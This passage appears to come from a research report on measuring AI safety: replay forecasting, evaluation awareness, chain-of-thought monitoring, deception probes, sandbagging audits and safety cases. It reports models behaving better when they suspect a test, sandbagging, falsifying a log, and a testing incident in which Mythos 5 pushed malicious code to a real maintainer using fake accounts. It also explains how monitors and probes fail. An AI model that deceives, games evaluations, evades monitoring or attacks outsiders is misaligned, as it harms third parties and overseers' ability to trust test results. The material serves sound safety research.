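However, for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Many rates barely changed, so that assumption was hard to beat. Where rates did change by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay forecast was closer than that assumption in 8 of 11 categories. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had looked something up. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21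 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix.

The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, then improved the method and registered a second set after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The headline results come from the second set. The first set's advantage over OpenAI's usual test could have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

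The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and software that calls the model directly. Agents are harder to replay because they act on outside systems, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers had another model imitate the responses of those systems. When the imitating model had enough background information, a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance.

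Replay makes large samples practical, at least for short chats, but even large samples can miss rare failures. The GPT-5.4 sample had about 700,000 conversations. If graders find no failures in a sample that size, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about one in 233,000, assuming they would notice every failure. For new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues assumed only that their audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. This raised the limit to about one in 35,000. They also note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million.

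Outside evaluators are further limited because they generally cannot see private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Forecasts with that error are accurate enough for a rough independent check. A regulator with the power to demand information could also require developers to file their forecasts before release and the measured rates afterwards. It would still have to check the grading, since the same faulty grader could miss a problem in both sets of figures.

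### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Two other methods are designed to estimate the rate of rare failures from smaller samples. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, then collect its harmful answers. To correct for the alteration, they count each answer as p/q of a failure, where p is the probability that the original model gives that answer and q is the probability that the copy does. An answer that the copy is 1,000 times as likely to give therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method can estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than direct testing needs. But it requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on small open models answering single questions.

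*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in a test. For each query, the researchers estimate the probability that it will produce the unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities tends to rise as the number of queries grows, and after a suitable logarithmic transformation the trend is close to a straight line. The researchers therefore fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts for the single most dangerous query were too low, the more dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time.

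Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to about a thousandfold, always with the same kind of query. They expect the method to work for billions of queries too, but going from 90,000 to a billion means extending the line by another factor of about 11,000, and they had no data showing that it stays straight that far. The method also cannot anticipate a trigger that is missing from the test. If a model misbehaved only when it saw a date in 2028, every query without such a date could have a probability of misbehavior close to zero, and the line fitted to those queries would forecast that the model will stay safe.

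## What if the system can tell that it is being tested?

A failure rate measured in tests is useful to the public only if the product behaves the same way in use. In 2015, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers noticed the discrepancy when they measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed it.

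Volkswagen's engineers wrote that switch deliberately, and an inspector with the source code could have found it. But a frontier model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. Some AI models also behave worse when they classify a situation as a test, whereas the cars always did better in the test.

### Stated and unstated awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. It is stated if the model mentions it in its answer or chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before answering or acting), and unstated if only the model's internal activity shows it.

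To measure stated awareness, researchers usually have a second model read the chains of thought and count how many mention the possibility of a test. They can also ask the model afterwards what the task was for. This reveals recognition that the model never mentioned, but the question itself may suggest the answer. The two methods can give very different results. *Evaluation Awareness* (O'Brien) cites AISI tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed any awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations less often (72%) but disclosed awareness more often (11%).

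Detecting awareness that a model does not state requires access to the network's internals. As a network processes a text, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. Researchers record h for many prompts that they have labelled "test" or "real use". They then fit a linear probe, which consists of weights w and a constant b chosen to make w·h + b positive for tests and negative for real use. If the probe also sorts new prompts correctly, the network's internal state contains information that distinguishes the two. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang et al., 2025) found that such probes work on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. The probes also classified current safety evaluations as tests, which suggests that the model already represents those evaluations as artificial. A working probe does not show that the model acts on this information.

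Anthropic has used a stricter measure for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its most capable models. An investigator reviews each transcript with interpretability tools, which read the model's internal computations, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The article criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in direction or size. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether to trust the test results less, or by how much.

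### How often do models suspect a test?

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports the highest recent figure, with a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considering that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This measure counts a passing doubt the same as a firm conclusion, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's 43%.

Apollo Research found stated awareness of being tested in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5 (a version saved during training), according to Forkast. The newer model may have suspected a test less often, or it may have written down its suspicions less often. The Opus 4.6 figures show that how often a model suspects a test and how often it says so can move in opposite directions.

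Suppose a developer runs 3,000 trials without a failure, which by the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.1%. Suppose also that the model suspected a test in 96% of the trials and, in the worst case, that suspicion always prevented misbehaviour. Then only the other 120 trials count as evidence, and the upper limit rises to 3/120, or 2.5%. The developer would need 75,000 trials without a failure to bring it back down to 0.1%. Even the 120 may mislead, since the situations that a model takes as real may be the ones that give it little reason to misbehave.

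This calculation gives the largest number of trials that test awareness could invalidate. The actual number may be lower, and if a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, all 3,000 trials count.

### Where the awareness comes from

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, traced the growth of this reasoning in OpenAI's o3 during a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. Stated awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests, although none of the training tasks concerned alignment. It stayed at zero in tests of ability.

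They also measured metagaming, their term for the broader habit of reasoning about how someone outside the scenario might grade or monitor the model. Metagaming increased in both kinds of test. They think it may be generally useful for earning reward, in which case more training of this kind would tend to increase it.

In one scenario, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a high score would block its release. As training went on, the model reasoned about the evaluation more often. This reasoning did not become more common when they changed the rule so that a low score would block release. Whether it increased therefore depended on the consequences of the model's score, so a rate measured in one scenario may be a poor guide to the rate in another.

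Another scenario gave the model a reason to falsify a log. Between the end of this stage and the released model, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and falsification and other misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Later training may have taught the model to act well for the right reasons, or to stop writing about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. They warn that training a model directly against reasoning about oversight could make that reasoning harder to detect.

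### Does recognising a test change what the model does?

The most direct experiment is to remove the awareness and run the test again. Researchers find a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to "this is a test", suppress it while the model works, and compare the results. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an account of one such experiment from an Anthropic system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. Suppressing one of these directions reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, so the increase was probably not caused just by disturbing the network. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour.

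An easier method is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line that read "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and the paper calls the result tentative. If it holds up, a test can misrepresent one version of a model much more than it misrepresents the next.

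OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but describing the evaluation's purpose shifted the success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the evaluation.

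Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* recounts that Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reached a similar view of the company's Gemini model. Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking exercise. A model that thinks its honesty is being tested has a reason to be honest, but one that thinks it is supposed to solve a puzzle may do whatever solves it. Awareness of a test can therefore make a model look better or worse behaved than it is, and evaluators cannot tell which from the percentage of transcripts that show awareness.

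### An evaluation that reached real people

In July 2026 this problem had effects outside the laboratory. UK AISI was testing the hacking ability of several frontier models with "capture the flag" exercises, where a model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off some safety filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that a model took unsanctioned action against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

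In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project run by a real person uninvolved in the exercise, and created fake accounts to pressure that person to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. During the run, the model called the people it was targeting "personas". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI was still unsure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

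AISI then tested whether the belief explained the behaviour (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). On a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer and the internet were real. They let the model continue from the edited summary, with another model simulating the outside world so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked it whether going ahead would hurt a real person. They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels of added information.

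After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every trial, counting trials in which it prepared a further step. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 trials. A mistaken belief that the target was simulated therefore cannot fully explain the attacks, because the model attacked under conditions where it gave the right answer when asked.

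Six of the seven models in the main comparison, not just Mythos 5, frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in just three models, all from Anthropic.

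The investigators also examined the reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and listed 15 kinds that they judged clearly invalid. Three of them show the pattern:

- The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be a planted AI agent. Many human developers keep such a file.
- The exercise had to be solvable and other routes looked blocked, so this route must be the intended one. This assumes what it is meant to prove.
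- The clock showed 2026, so the environment must be artificial. It was 2026.

Every invalid reason favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability does not explain the errors. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They lacked the training details needed to check this, and much of their evidence comes from the model's own statements.

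Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model has written that nothing there is real. Models can make the same claim in real situations, as Mythos 5 did about a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often models in the company's real internal traffic appeared to believe they were in a simulation.

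### Better training or better recognition?

To see how widespread the behaviour was, AISI built 100 simulated exercises and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rates for Anthropic's later models were 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

The later Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often, which makes this apparent rapid progress in alignment less certain. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs, but identified the purpose in 45% of cases when the researchers asked afterwards. If Opus 5.5's 300 clean runs were independent, they would ordinarily put its rate below about 1%, but that limit may apply only to situations that the model takes for a test.

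AISI concludes that it cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains it. The models' stated reasons give some support to the training explanation. When Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 held back, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. This evidence is weak, however, because a model that suspected an alignment test might give the same reasons.

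By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's 32% figure may overstate what it would do on the real internet, because its output described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

More realistic tests would help, which is one reason Williams and colleagues replay real conversations instead of inventing prompts. Evaluators can also compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use, as the researchers did with Volkswagen's cars. OpenAI has begun to track the difference between the two. Its *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) discusses awareness as a problem for the company's fixed sets of tests, which it combines with monitoring, simulated deployment and adversarial auditing. Anthropic asks its models to behave consistently whether or not they think they are being tested. That may be a more realistic goal than keeping capable models from noticing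 tests, but someone has to check that the models meet it.

A direct way to investigate the dispute would be to suppress the awareness signal in Opus 5.5 and rerun the 100 exercises. If the attacks returned, awareness would be the likelier explanation for their earlier absence. If they did not, that would strengthen the case that better training explains it, provided the suppression had actually removed the awareness. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals for this kind of work, and that without it governments may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control.

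## Can inspectors look inside the model instead?

An inspector with access to more than a model's answers can also examine its chain of thought and its activations, the numbers its network computes while it processes a text. Either could distinguish two models that behave identically in every test or, in Santos-Grueiro's terms, two hypotheses that predict the same outputs. So far, researchers have shown that this works mainly for deception they set up themselves.

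### What the chain of thought adds

A model that does badly on a test may lack the ability, or it may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its answers can look the same in both cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives sandbagging as an example of misbehaviour that the chain of thought can help reveal and that is hard to establish from actions alone. Highly destructive actions, by contrast, are usually enough to establish misbehaviour without the chain of thought.

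Developers generally use a second model, called a monitor, to read these texts. To measure how much the chain of thought helps, OpenAI showed a monitor different parts of the record and asked it questions whose answers the researchers already knew. In some tests, they added a hint to a problem and asked the monitor whether the hint had changed the model's answer. The monitor's score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that asking the model follow-up questions, and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the model's replies, improved detection further.

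However, the chain of thought is not a complete record of what produced an answer. In one set of health questions, the researchers' change to the question shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that appeared unrelated to the change. A written plan to deceive is therefore strong evidence of misalignment, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence of alignment. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in this kind of monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may not last.

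Outside checkers may also see less of the reasoning text than the developer does. When AISI tested Astra, the interface gave the testers summaries of the model's reasoning, and up to 80% of those summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

### How to train a probe for deception

Nobody can simply read a model's activations, so researchers train probes on them. The probes described earlier separate tests from real use, and a deception probe works the same way with different labels. Apollo Research built one for Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). The main steps are:

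1. Write pairs of prompts that tell the model to speak either honestly or dishonestly, and follow both with the same factual statement. Because the statement is identical, the probe cannot separate the pair by its wording.
2. Run each text through the model and record the activations at one layer. For each token (a word or part of a word), Llama-3.3-70B produces a list h of 8,192 numbers.
3. Label the honest examples 0 and the dishonest ones 1. Then choose weights w and a constant b so that p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) is close to the right label as often as possible.
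4. Score a new answer by averaging over its tokens.
5. Choose a threshold above which an answer counts as deceptive.

As an example of step 3, suppose h had only two numbers, 2 and 1, and training had produced the weights w = (1.5, −1) and the constant b = −1. Then w·h + b = 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and p is about 0.73, so the probe rates "deceptive" as more likely than not.

Apollo Research then tested the probe on situations unlike the training pairs. In one, a model acting as a stock trader used inside information and hid this from its manager. The probe separated honest from deceptive answers with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, depending on the test. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

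AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but anyone using the probe has to pick one. Apollo Research set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat answers unrelated to deception. At that setting, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive answers.

If deception were rare, most of the probe's flags would be false alarms even at these error rates. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million answers, the probe would catch 95 to 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct. An inspector could use the flags to decide which answers to examine, but could not treat a single flag as proof of deception.

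For a claim that deception is absent, an unflagged answer matters more than a flagged one. If the probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, an unflagged answer multiplies the odds of deception by 0.05/0.99, or about 1/20. A passed behavioural test cannot lower the odds if a deceptive model would also have passed it. But the 95% figure comes from deception that the researchers had arranged. If the probe caught only half of the deception that arises by itself, an unflagged answer would only about halve the odds. If it caught 1%, the same as its false alarm rate, its result would not be evidence either way.

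### Why the scores may not carry over

Nobody has measured that rate for unplanned deception, because that requires a collection of known cases. Researchers can label their own examples because they told the model to lie or built a scenario that led it to. *White Box Control at UK AISI*, a progress report on experiments that largely replicated Apollo Research's detection methods, shows how much the labels depend on researchers having caused the behavior. The team used a prompt to make models sandbag, mostly on multiple-choice tests, and counted an answer as sandbagging only if the model had answered correctly without the prompt and incorrectly with it. An inspector who suspects that a new model is sandbagging can't label its answers this way, because there is no honest run to compare them with.

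A probe may also respond to clues in the text instead of to anything hidden. Boxo, Neelappa and Raval (2026), in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, tested probes in three settings, including sandbagging. When they removed the textual evidence of the behaviour, AUROC fell by 10 to 30 points (for example, from 0.95 to between 0.65 and 0.85). A monitor that only reads text could have found the same clues, so inspectors most need a probe when the clues are missing, which is when these probes performed worse.

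A model can also be misaligned without representing itself as deceptive. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for believing that the person it attacked was simulated. If a model's internal state reflects such a belief, a probe trained on deliberate lies might not detect a problem. And a probe examines only the computation during the test, so it may miss misbehaviour that the test doesn't trigger.

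Apollo Research concluded that probes were promising for monitoring but did not yet perform well enough to be a robust defence against deception. A regulator could reasonably investigate a model because a probe flagged it, but would have much less reason to approve a model because the probe flagged nothing.

### Auditing games

Researchers can test inspection methods more realistically with auditing games. A red team trains a model to have a hidden objective or to underperform, and a blue team investigates the model without knowing what the red team did. The red team knows the answer, so researchers can check whether the blue team was right.

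Anthropic ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The red team trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The red team then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and not to reveal this. The model also exploited flaws left out of this later training, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, not just specific habits.

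Three of the four blue teams that investigated had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams searched the training data, questioned the model and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often recognise as concepts.

The game is the best evidence so far that an inspector's access level can determine whether an audit succeeds. But it had only four teams and one model, and the training data contained documents describing the flaws that the model had learned to exploit. If a model develops a hidden objective by accident, its training data may not contain such documents. The teams also never audited a model without a hidden objective, so the game could not measure how often they would have falsely reported one.

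AISI reported a harder game in December 2025, with ten methods for detecting sandbagging. The red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions while the others did not sandbag. The blue team tried methods based on the models' outputs, activations and further training, but could not reliably tell the two groups apart. Methods that used only outputs failed because a strong model imitating a weak one can produce the same outputs.

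Further training was more useful, though not for detecting sandbagging. After training on a single correct demonstration of the task, the sandbagging models performed at full strength. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A regulator that wants to know whether a model can help someone build a weapon might not need that proof, because it can train a copy to perform at full strength and measure the result. This requires permission to retrain the model and at least one correct answer to train on, and it doesn't reveal whether the model has a hidden objective.

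Taylor (2026) writes in *Loss of Oversight* that undesired behaviour is usually much harder to catch when a model cannot recognise it by introspection, and gives AISI's most difficult sandbagging models as an example. Asking such a model about its aims would not help, and there may be no internal sign of concealment for a probe to find.

### Are models becoming harder to read?

*Loss of Oversight*, which UK AISI published in May 2026, draws on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and the institute's own analysis. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade and rates each by its likelihood and the damage it would do. UK AISI sorts what inspectors can examine into four categories: activations, the chain of thought, a system's actions, and messages between AI systems. The chain of thought is currently the most informative of these. Observing actions alone provides a minimum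 level of oversight, but not enough. Products are starting to use some simple methods based on activations, such as linear probes, but UK AISI judges the more advanced ones too immature to compensate if the chain of thought stops being informative.

The most serious possible change would be a move to latent reasoning architectures, in which the model reasons in its internal state and need not write its reasoning out in words. The experts disagreed about whether such designs will replace today's. Current systems mostly store memories as text, but future ones might store them as lists of numbers or keep updating their weights between sessions. If the weights changed after an inspection, the inspector's approval would apply to a version of the model that no longer existed.

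Developers could also train models to be honest about their own conduct, for instance by confessing when they have broken a rule. Many of the experts thought this could become a central part of oversight with enough work. They disagreed about whether honesty learned in training would persist in real use, a problem shared by every other trained behaviour.

By December, AISI had measurements as well as forecasts. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

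One of these properties is the need to write. If a model can solve a problem only by working through it in text, the text has to contain much of the real reasoning. To test for this need, AISI gave models competition mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. OpenAI's system card gives an earlier AISI estimate of 30.9 minutes for Astra, against 3.6 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautioned that the earlier figure for Astra might be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. Even so, inspectors can no longer assume that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve problems this hard.

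Models have also had little control over what they write while reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this limitation as reassuring, because a model that cannot shape its reasoning text cannot easily make it misleading. That reassurance no longer held about six months later, when AISI told models to follow a rule about how they wrote their reasoning. Astra complied in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%, though control was much weaker over long stretches of reasoning. The result covers models given explicit instructions and doesn't show how often models do anything similar in ordinary use.

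These tests measure what a model could do, so they don't show that Astra's reasoning text is misleading in practice. AISI made no claim about how easy Astra is to monitor overall. OpenAI's tests, which included conditions where nobody encouraged the model to hide anything, found a decline in monitorability. Monitors given only the chain of thought got less information from Astra than from GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. Monitors given only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but those given the whole record generally did worse.

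The trend may continue, because some of its causes seem to be part of making models more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pre-training improves a model's ability to reason without writing, and that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase its ability to control what it writes. Measures of these two abilities are imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor, but together they led the researchers to expect that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as developers scale models up.

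AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning to carry out. A regulator could therefore accept monitoring results as evidence about some kinds of harm and not others, provided someone re-measures these properties for each new model. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice already provides for reports on monitorability to be filed with the AI Office. OpenAI has said it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. Outsiders could hold the company to that only if it published the limit as a number and someone other than OpenAI could measure monitorability against it.

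## Can a structured safety argument carry the burden of proof?

Proofs, tests and probes each support only part of the claim that a model is safe enough to release. Engineers who build reactors and aircraft also have to combine partial evidence, and they do it in a structured argument called a safety case. The developer writes the case, a reviewer looks for weaknesses in it, and a decision-maker, such as a company board or a regulator, uses it to decide whether to go ahead. Under the method described in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, everyone assumes the system is unsafe unless the argument shows otherwise, so the burden of proof falls on the developer.

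### What goes into a safety case

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown that they were safe by following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not make a company think through all the ways its own system might fail. A safety case has four parts:

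- The scope says which system the case covers and how people will use it.
- The objective says what "safe enough" means.
- The arguments break the objective down into smaller claims that together imply it.
- The evidence, such as test results, supports those smaller claims.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches a case meant to show that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Testing alone could never show this, because by the rule of three it would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event.

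A safety case also differs from a safety framework, the company-wide policy that some laws now require developers to publish. A framework might require extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. A developer that follows its framework still has to argue, in the safety case, that models that can't do those things are safe enough to release.

There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, partly because serious accidents are rare. Most practitioners consider them effective, while critics say they give false assurance because an adequate case is very hard to write or review.

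### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

The simplest argument is that the model cannot cause the harm even if it tries. This requires experts to agree on a set of dangerous abilities and evaluations to show that the model has none of them. Users may later get more out of the same model, so the sketch in *Safety cases for frontier AI* adds a margin for a year of better prompting and tools, and for some additional training. Once improvements exceed that margin, the developer has to write a new safety case.

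This argument stops working as models improve. Constantin (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's Astra had come close to the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Once a model is that capable, a developer can still argue that safeguards would stop the harm, or that the model can be trusted not to cause it. The argument from trust is a claim about alignment, so the developer has to show that misalignment is absent.

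OpenAI relied on both alignment and safeguards for Astra. It wanted the model to meet a very high standard of alignment, with safeguards as a second layer that could quickly detect and contain harmful actions.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital wants to use a frontier model as an agent that repairs faults in its appointment software. The agent would handle about 100,000 tasks a year. It needs access to the patient database, so the developer can't argue that it is unable to leak or delete records. Instead, the developer claims that the chance of the agent doing so without permission is at most 1% per year. The numbers are invented, but the structure is typical.

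| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts a forbidden action in at most 1 in 10,000 tasks | 30,000 replayed repair tasks without an attempt, and a deception probe that flagged nothing | The agent recognised the replays as tests |
| Safeguards miss at most 1 in 1,000 attempts | 3,000 trials in which testers told the agent to get past the safeguards, all unsuccessful | The agent did not try its hardest |
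| The agent behaves in the hospital as it did in the tests | Deployment records showing the model version, its permissions and every blocked action | The developer updates the model, or the records miss some actions |

The rule of three turns the test results into upper bounds for the first two sub-claims. After 30,000 clean trials, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the agent makes at most ten attempts in 100,000 tasks. After 3,000 blocked attacks, it can say with the same confidence that at most one attempt in 1,000 gets through. If both bounds hold, the expected number of successful attempts a year is at most 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, so the chance of one or more is at most 1%.

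The probe is there in case the agent behaves well only in tests. The deployment records let the hospital check the argument after release. In the first month, the agent would do about 8,300 tasks and, at a rate of 1 in 10,000, should make fewer than one forbidden attempt on average. If the records contained five, the first sub-claim would almost certainly be false, since that rate would produce five or more in fewer than one month in 500.

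Multiplying the two rates also assumes that the agent's own attempts are no more likely to succeed than the staged ones. An agent that acted only when it noticed a gap in the safeguards could succeed far more often. Littlewood and Strigini's warning about safeguards that fail together also applies.

### How doubt adds up

If a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the three sub-claims and treats them as independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. To be 90% confident in the whole argument, the reviewer would need to be about 96.5% confident in each sub-claim, or about 99% if there were ten. The hospital's records might still be safe if one sub-claim were false, for example if the safeguards were poor but the agent never tried anything. The 73% is therefore a measure of how well the argument supports its conclusion, and the conclusion may be more likely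 than that to be true.

Evaluation awareness can undermine all three sub-claims at once, so they are not independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent recognises tests and changes its behaviour in them. If it does, each sub-claim has an independent 50% chance of being true, and if it does not, all three are true. The reviewer's confidence in each sub-claim is still 90%, but the probability that all three are true is 82.5%, rather than the 73% for independent sub-claims, because the failures tend to occur together. If the reviewer learns that the agent does change its behaviour in tests, confidence in the whole argument drops to 12.5%.

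A shared flaw does more damage when a developer presents two arguments as backups for each other. Suppose that either good safeguards or a trustworthy model would be enough, and that the reviewer is 90% confident in each. The chance that both fail is 1% if the two are independent, but 5% with the shared flaw just described. A third argument that relies on the same tests would help less than it appears to, so a reviewer should ask for some evidence that does not depend on how the model behaves during testing.

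### Do AI safety cases come too late?

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases have departed from the practice they are supposedly based on. In established industries, engineers start by identifying what could go wrong, then reduce those risks as they design the system and keep updating the case until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model by reporting that its developer found no serious problem in it. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design. Testing what happens when a bird hits it is only one step in the safety argument.

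Feakins and colleagues suggest that a safety case for AI could cover changes to training that limit a model's knowledge of weapons. It could also cover the decision, before development starts, about whether to build a model whose reasoning will be harder to read. They criticise one published template because it offers only evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks, and no argument for why that evidence is enough. If developers leave out the parts of the method that made it useful in other industries, its record there is no longer a reason to use it for AI.

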